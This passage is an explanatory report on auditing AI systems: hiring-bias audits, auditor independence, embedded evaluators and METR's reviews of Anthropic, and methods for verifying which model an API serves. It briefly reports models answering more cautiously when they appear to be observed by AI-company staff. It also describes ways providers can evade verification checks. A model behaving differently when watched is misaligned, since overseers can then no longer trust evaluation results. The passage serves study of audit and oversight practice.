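Researchers have found few of these audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

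The low number doesn't prove that most employers are breaking the law, because the law doesn't cover all such software and employers decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover software if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer could conclude that the law doesn't cover its software because recruiters are also involved. That argument would be weak for the hiring assistant, since no recruiter reads the applications below the cut-off.

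The published audits are also hard to interpret. Of the 116, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Where an audit gave the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each ratio. The true ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases under their most cautious assumption, and in 28% if these applicants resembled the others.

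Some audits didn't use the employer's own results. The law lets several employers pool their data, and it allows artificial test data when there are too few real applicants. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't reveal anything about the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

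Comparing scores at the median is another weakness, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. The tool in the earlier example would get a ratio of 0.92 in its published audit even if the employer selected only 1% of applicants and the real ratio was 0.76. Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues warned in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure would miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores are 10% less spread out, the ratio is exactly 1 at the median but about 0.68 at a cut-off that selects 5% of the more varied group.

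In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The city's complaints line also misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls, so they never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

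Even perfect enforcement wouldn't help the applicant who missed a year of work through illness, because the audits don't have to cover disability. Illinois has taken a broader approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Disclosing information instead of promising fair outcomes

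Raman and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't require general-purpose models to meet a fixed outcome, such as a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8. Researchers don't yet know how far bias in a general model carries over into the products built on it, so a developer couldn't reliably meet such a requirement. They want regulators to require instead that developers and deployers gather information and disclose it to the people who can use it.

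Under this proposal, developers would study how their training decisions affect fairness later on, or give outside researchers enough information to do so. They would also disclose which companies use their models and for what. Otherwise, when a product discriminates, the model's developer and the company that deployed it can blame each other. Disclosure could also help reveal whether one model rejects the same person at many employers.

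Deployers would disclose which groups their users belong to, what people use the system for, and how it uses personal information to tailor its answers. They would share some of this only with auditors or regulators. Deployers would also test their systems before and after release, on real and artificial data, and let outsiders run their own tests.

This is a good argument against demanding a single fairness score from a developer, but a much weaker one for excusing the hiring vendor from a limit on outcomes, because the vendor knows what its product is for. Raman and colleagues accept that laws about a specific use can set such limits. They also warn against relying on information alone, and the weakly enforced Local Law 144 is a good example of that problem.

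Vladimirova and colleagues propose a standard form for such disclosures, the *Fairness Card*. It has eight required parts:

1. The model and product, including any differences between them.
2. The intended users and uses.
3. The harms under test.
4. The groups and combinations of groups.
5. The prompts, settings and treatment of refusals.
6. The measures, scoring method and pass mark.
7. The steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects.
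8. The plan for monitoring after release.

Researchers could use a shorter card for experiments on a single model. For a commercial product, the card would have to cover the whole system that customers use, including its filters. If the company can't release some of the data, it would explain why, say who has seen the data, and describe how withholding it limits the results.

Like other forms, the card could become paperwork that companies cite as proof of fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises only what companies disclose and leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can see and dispute each choice. They admit that a company could still choose prompts that make its product look fairer.

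They also acknowledge that the card doesn't directly solve unfairness in decisions about jobs or credit. The hiring vendor would need to add the employer's cut-off, the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose group is unknown. Without those figures, the employer can't tell whether a difference of less than three points is real, due to chance, or the result of a cut-off that almost nobody passes.

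## Commissioning and judging an independent audit

Few employers have the staff to run all these tests, and a vendor with fifty customers won't want each of them testing its product separately. One independent audit could serve them all. An *audit* is an assessment of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Its value depends on who did it, what they examined and what they took on trust, and a customer can't learn any of that from the words "independently audited" on a website.

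### From scope to expiry

Suppose the hiring vendor commissions an audit of its three claims. The vendor and the auditor agree to cover the release, employer and jobs named in those claims. They also list what the audit leaves out, such as other languages, so that customers don't assume a pass covers more than was tested. The criteria are the three claims and their limits. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming a company's choices, so this auditor might add a separate 2% limit for answers about illness and career gaps.

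The contract should guarantee the auditor the access it needs to check each claim, and let it widen the scope if it finds a problem. Before starting, the auditor discloses any other business it does with the vendor. It then draws its own sample of applicants' questions and repeats some of the vendor's tests to see whether the vendor ran them as described. It also confirms that its test copy matches the product applicants use.

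Next, the vendor reads a draft and corrects factual errors, which is fair but can decide the result. Suppose the auditor first counts 13 false answers out of 1,000. The upper end of the confidence interval is 2.2%, so the 2% claim is unresolved. The vendor then shows that four of the 13 were true under ranking rules that the employer had just changed. With nine false answers, the upper end falls to 1.7% and the claim passes. The vendor has no reason to point out false answers that the auditor marked as true, so the auditor should also recheck some of the answers it marked as true.

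The auditor should also publish what changed between drafts. In March, METR (2026) published two dated versions of a review of an Anthropic report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model might undermine the people using it. Each version had an appendix explaining how the two differed.

The final report gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. The vendor's board might get the full report and its customers a shorter version. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true, for example because the vendor has changed the ranking method.

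### Auditing a model, a system or an organisation

An audit of a *model* examines what the model can do and how it behaves on its own. An audit of a *system* covers the finished product, including its prompts, filters and ranking method. An audit of an *organisation* also looks at how a company decides what to release, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents.

An auditor can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make one:

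- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier one. For example, the vendor might have built a special version of the assistant for one large employer.
- The company changes a prompt, filter or tool, so the audited settings are no longer the ones in use.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe when someone combines them.
- The public product is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a badly protected internal server and run it without its safeguards.

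They conclude that auditors of frontier developers should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware. This makes sense for a developer that may run its most dangerous models only internally, but it would be excessive for the hiring vendor, since the three claims are about one product. An organisational audit would be useful if the employer wanted to know whether future releases were likely to meet the same limits, because that depends on the vendor's procedures.

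The employer would also learn little about fairness from an organisational audit of the developer. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Discrimination might count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor could easily spend the whole budget on cyberattacks.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The grade is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

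| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Most of the company's statements, including that it has no undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records, interviews | That the areas it sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
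| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Only that nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

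At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would be taking the company's word that customers get the version tested. An AAL-2 auditor checks whether they do, repeats some of the company's tests, and compares the company's decisions with its written policies. These checks should expose carelessness or selective reporting of results, but probably not a determined fraud.

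Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Outside assessors with access to non-public information usually got it through individual contracts that let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. By the standards of some other industries, an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit.

The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, aren't yet feasible because the tools and institutions for them don't exist. An AAL-3 auditor would need reliable records of how a company uses its computing power, automatic monitoring over several years, and continuous access to internal messages about safety. Someone other than the company would have to pay. An AAL-4 auditor would also need hardware that can prove which programs it has run, and records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. AAL-4 is meant to catch a well-funded company that is trying hard to cheat.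 Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be necessary for verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China.

The levels are a useful vocabulary, but nobody has yet shown that auditors working at AAL-2 find more faults than those at AAL-1. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a larger market for audits.

Some recent work has gone beyond AAL-1. METR, the evaluator whose sabotage review is described above, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. This resembles AAL-2 in length and access, but METR studied only how much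 AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

### Who pays and who selects

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that finds too much fault may not get the next contract, so it has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

Leniency makes a favourable report less informative. Suppose one vendor in five has a serious fault. If an auditor reports 90% of such faults and never invents one, a vendor with a clean report has about a 2% chance of having a fault. If a more lenient auditor reports only 40% of them, the chance is 13%, not much better than the 20% a buyer would have assumed without an audit.

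A company can also shop around for a favorable audit. If each auditor has an independent 20% chance of missing a particular fault, a company that privately commissions five audits has a 67% chance of getting at least one report that misses it, and can publish only that report. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

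The best evidence on auditors' payment comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. An AI audit also requires more judgement than a pollution reading, so it would be harder to recheck.

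Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets this test presumably depends on how much of its income comes from Anthropic.

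METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

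These are reasonable concerns about any evaluator, but METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from using AI to do AI research and wrote that the assessment did not "adequately" support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too poorly worded to provide much evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. This is only one case, and a company might react differently to a finding that threatened a major release.

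### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" days later.

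A coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum replied with a letter setting out conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the coalition asked for the same access as the companies' internal risk assessors, direct contact with the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each company. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter. The coalition includes METR, so some of its members would be doing the evaluations.

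Other experts doubt that people who work inside a company can stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks that auditors need access to staff even more than to documents. But he also expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

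Testing a model from inside a company might also affect the results. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which gave models the same tasks while varying whom they appeared to be talking to. The models' answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might see slightly safer behaviour than the public does.

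### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, despite their promises. Its account relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

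The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and banning anyone from working inside two companies at once. Observers might protect secrets, but employees may be less frank about safety problems in front of them.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

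Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its terms for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) explains in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can demand redactions in a few categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

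METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), begun in August and published in November, shows how much redaction can still matter. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

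Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. They can, however, see the uncertainty in METR's estimate from test scores, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research would probably speed up the whole industry, which Amodei says he wants to avoid. But Reuters notes that evaluators can need some of the information a company considers secret to explain a risk.

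One solution is to show the full evidence to a second independent body that doesn't compete with the company. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic in November about METR's report. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". A regulator or another evaluator could examine trade secrets confidentially, and may be better suited to this than a parliamentary committee.

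The public can learn something new even from a redacted review. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without access to the private report, METR would have had difficulty seeing how close Anthropic was to that threshold.

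### What the law and the White House accord require

According to the Transparency Coalition, an Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 and sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publication of the results. A developer can release several models in a year, so an annual report may cover a model that customers no longer use by the time they read it. Massachusetts senators have proposed independent evaluations of catastrophic risk every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies.

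At the federal level, companies have made only voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In December they agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

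The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Anthropic, which chose Accenture in September, may already have met this part of the accord.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its safety controls. Although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, she is right that the accord leaves these points open.

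None of these rules covers the hiring vendor. Its customers are more likely to see a commercial certificate. Desai mentions a new service that combines quarterly technical tests of AI agents with a *SOC 2* examination, in which an accounting firm checks a technology company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Testing that often is a sensible response to frequent updates. But an employer would still have to check whether the tests covered false answers and unfair rankings, because a vendor with excellent security could still sell a discriminatory product.

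### Accreditation and lessons from financial auditing

California has passed two laws to decide who may call themselves an AI auditor. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to write standards. AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. With a register, a vendor's customers could check that the auditor it hired exists and has met some minimum requirements, but they would learn more if the register also recorded the auditor's past mistakes and conflicts of interest.

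Accrediting auditors will probably be difficult if Chiodo is right about the skills they need. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Such people are scarce and can earn far more at AI companies. If regulators set the entry requirements too high, there may be too few auditors, while low requirements would let weak auditors sell official-looking certificates. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors by level and speciality, and letting them form teams with subcontractors. A firm that understands hiring law could then work with one that can test language models.

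They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This non-profit body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after an auditing failure. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed as well. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so an honest but unwelcome audit would have put both fees at risk. Congress also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it moved the job of hiring the auditor from each company's managers to a committee of its board.

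The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which should make auditors careful. But that threat didn't make Andersen careful enough, and investors lost their money before its reputation suffered. An AI auditor's mistakes might take even longer to discover. For example, if an auditor wrongly approves a hiring assistant, rejected applicants may never learn of the mistake.

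Inspecting financial auditors hasn't eliminated inadequate audits, but it does reveal them. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2023, its staff found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. There is no comparable figure for AI audits because no body routinely re-examines them.

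Companies still pay for their own financial audits after these reforms. For AI, Brundage and colleagues require payment from another source only at AAL-3 and above. The Gujarat experiment suggests doing this at lower levels too. For instance, several employers that use the hiring assistant could pay into a fund and let an industry body choose the auditor, so that the vendor could not dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked.

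### Whether published audits change what companies do

The best-known evidence comes from face analysis. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did worst on women with darker skin. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after the three companies had released new versions. The new versions' error rates for women with darker skin were 18 to 30 percentage points lower, at about 2% to 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't named, had rates of 31% and 23%.

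This suggests that naming companies and publishing comparable results can work. But the researchers didn't assign companies to the audit at random, and some may already have been working on improvements. They also used the same photographs both times, so a company could have tuned its program to them. Wrong guesses about a person's sex are also easy to measure, while a company can dispute the result of a safety audit for years.

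Later work is less encouraging. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors want. In New York City, employers can publish a poor result from a bias audit of their hiring software and carry on as before. The Gujarat factories did cut their pollution, but they faced a regulator that could punish them.

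There seem to be no before-and-after studies of safety audits of language models. The existing evidence is about documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that both Anthropic's report and METR's review changed during the process. METR also obtained extra non-public evidence by following up on Anthropic's arguments. An outside reviewer can therefore improve the case a company makes for its safety, but nobody has measured whether the company then trains or releases its models differently.

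An employer can attach a consequence to the audit itself without waiting for that research. It could commit in its contract to stop using the assistant if an auditor finds that more than 2% of the answers are false.

### Questions to ask about an audit report

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which version, uses and risks did the auditor examine? | The report names a product or company but no version |
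| Who set the criteria, and when? | The company chose them after seeing results |
| What did the auditor accept on the company's word? | The report doesn't separate the company's statements from the auditor's own findings |
| Did the auditor confirm that it tested the product people use? | The company supplied a special copy that nobody compared with the original |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does it sell to the company? | The auditor helped design what it is judging |
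| Did the company commission other audits? | It won't say, or it published only the favourable one |
| Who could remove text, and does the missing evidence affect the conclusion? | The company approved the report, or nobody marked the cuts |
| What changed after the company read the draft? | A failure became a pass without explanation |
| Who can check the auditor's work? | No regulator, accreditation body or second auditor may see the evidence |
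| What happens if the company fails? | The contract sets no deadline for repairs and no penalty |
| When does the conclusion lapse? | The certificate has a date of issue but no conditions for withdrawing it |

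## Keeping a claim valid after release

When an auditor confirms that at most 2% of the hiring assistant's answers about ranking are false, that finding applies to the assistant as it was during the test. The employer may use the assistant for years afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### How a true claim goes stale

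Customers usually reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can change the model without changing anything the customer sees. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including further training, a new system prompt, replacing the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, and *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.

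Changes around the model can matter as much as changes to the model itself. For instance, if Anthropic removed the system prompt that made Claude Fable 5.1 safer in its tests, the model could lose most of that improvement.

A claim can also become false when the users change but the software doesn't. In the vendor's test record, 5 of the 100 questions about illness or career gaps got false answers, compared with 4 of the other 900. If such questions rose from 10% to 40% of the total, the expected rate of false answers would rise from 0.9% to about 2.3%, which is over the vendor's limit.

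### Versions, triggers and retests

The vendor first needs a record of everything that affects the assistant's behaviour, with the dates each version was in use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep a log for each new model version, covering the data and methods used for the update and any changes to the surrounding code. The vendor's log should also include its system prompt, filters and ranking method, and each employer's job criteria and cut-off.

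The vendor should then decide in advance which events trigger a new test.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | All three claims |
| The vendor retrains the assistant or changes its prompts or filters | All three claims, unless the change cannot affect the ranking |
| The employer changes its criteria or cut-off | All three claims, since the correct answers about ranking change too |
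| Applicants start asking different questions | False answers, on a new sample of questions |
| A complaint reveals a new kind of failure | The claim it concerns, with added questions of that kind |

Rerunning a fixed set of questions is a good way to find out whether an update made the assistant worse. Suppose the vendor repeats its 1,000 questions. Two of the nine false answers are now true, but 12 true answers are now false, which makes 19 false answers in total. If the two totals came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. But the vendor can compare the answers question by question. Only 14 changed between true and false, and if the update made no difference overall, each was equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is then:

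2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.3%

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one or two of the 14 changes could go against the majority. The update therefore probably did some harm. Whether or not it did, the 19 false answers exceed the vendor's limit of 11, so the vendor can no longer make the claim.

A fixed set of questions can't reveal that applicants have started asking different things, and a vendor that uses it repeatedly may end up tuning the assistant to it. The vendor therefore also needs a sample of recent questions, and an auditor could keep part of the fixed set secret.

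Finally, the vendor has to withdraw any conclusion whose conditions no longer hold. It should mark the old result as expired wherever it advertised that result, and tell the employers that relied on it. The result is still true of the old release, so the vendor should archive it rather than delete it.

### Checking which model is answering

This procedure depends on the vendor and the developer recording changes honestly, and a company can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. It identifies 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

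Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. This kind of test can be wrong, and the three services may not represent the other 14. Zhang and colleagues also caution that passing once doesn't show that a service will keep using the same model. An employer should therefore ask where its vendor buys access.

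Simple tests on a model's answers reliably detect a substituted model only when it is very different from the original. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several. Earlier researchers had trained programs to tell different companies' models apart with about 98% accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues used the method to distinguish models from their own quantized versions, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help, because a system prompt can tell it to give a false one. Standard benchmarks barely separated the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

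A more careful test compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the version that the auditor tested and one from the current service. If P and Q are the two collections, the difference between them is:

difference = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

The tester shuffles the answers between the collections many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. An auditor could use this method on a closed model by saving enough answers during the audit. But the test detected nothing when Cai and colleagues used a quantized model to answer only 20% of requests. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

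Honest providers cause difficulties too, because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test designed to allow for this. The tester runs the claimed model and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the service. For each *token*, a word or part of a word, let s be the model's surprise at that token, H the surprise it would expect on average, and σ² the variance of that surprise. The score for the whole answer is:

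z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Unusual settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. The tester then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest service would normally produce.

In 13 of 16 simulated cases, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that used another model for one request in ten. It needed 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in API charges. In one of the other three cases, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the test never caught it. Two older methods caught nothing in the cases where the researchers compared them with the test.

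Across 26 apparently honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Someone who tested that service every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a flag should lead to an investigation rather than an accusation. The test also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model. For the hiring assistant, the tester would need the vendor's adapted weights.

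Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the probabilities that the API reports. The method could detect a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But some APIs don't report probabilities, and a tiny change in the probabilities may have no effect on applicants. The vendor could rerun the full test when the method detects a change.

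### Proof from secure hardware

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. Secure enclaves already let auditors test a model confidentially. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this so that customers can check that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit.

Their method relies on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It also relies on *attestation*, a statement signed with a secret key in the chip that identifies the software running in the enclave. The process has three steps:

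1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer quantizes it inside another enclave, which signs a record linking the original to the smaller version.
2. The developer and the auditor load the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result, with hashes of the model and the test.
3. The developer serves the model from an enclave that refuses to load a model with the wrong hash. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the question, the model and the test result.

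The prototype was slow because its enclave had no graphics processor. It ran a small quantized Llama model at fewer than two tokens a second. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as running the unquantized model on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce that factor to about five. Cai and colleagues tested such a processor and found that security features reduced a small model's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

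Attestation moves trust from the company running the model to the chip maker. It is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the hardware, which a dishonest provider would have. Researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel processors and then passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work outside the protected area.

Even when the hardware works as intended, the signature covers only what someone chose to include in the record. If the record leaves out the vendor's system prompt and the employer's ranking criteria, either company could change them without invalidating it. The record also cannot show that the test was any good.

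### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider prove that it ran a specified calculation without revealing the model, and doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. It can then send each answer with a proof that those weights produced it.

Customers can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but creating one takes far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 13 minutes. Doing this once for each of the vendor's 1,000 test questions would take one processor more than nine days. The paper also cites a much faster figure from a company blog, 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, a provider could prove its answers as it produced them.

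*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong and Liu, 2026) shows that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the provider ran a large model. A dishonest provider can keep the advertised structure and number of parameters but choose weights that reduce the actual computation to that of a much smaller model. This would deceive a customer who was paying for size. It matters less if an auditor has tested the model with exactly those weights, because the customer then knows how that model performed, whatever its effective size.

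| Method | What the checker needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing saved and current answers | Enough answers from the tested version | Quantized or occasional substitutes go unnoticed |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | Close relatives of the model can pass |
| Tracking probabilities | An API that reports them | The change may be harmless, or the first version may already have been wrong |
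| Attestation | The provider's cooperation, trust in the chip maker | Someone breaks the hardware or changes a prompt outside the record |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's cooperation, a great deal of computing | The proven model is poor, or smaller than it looks |

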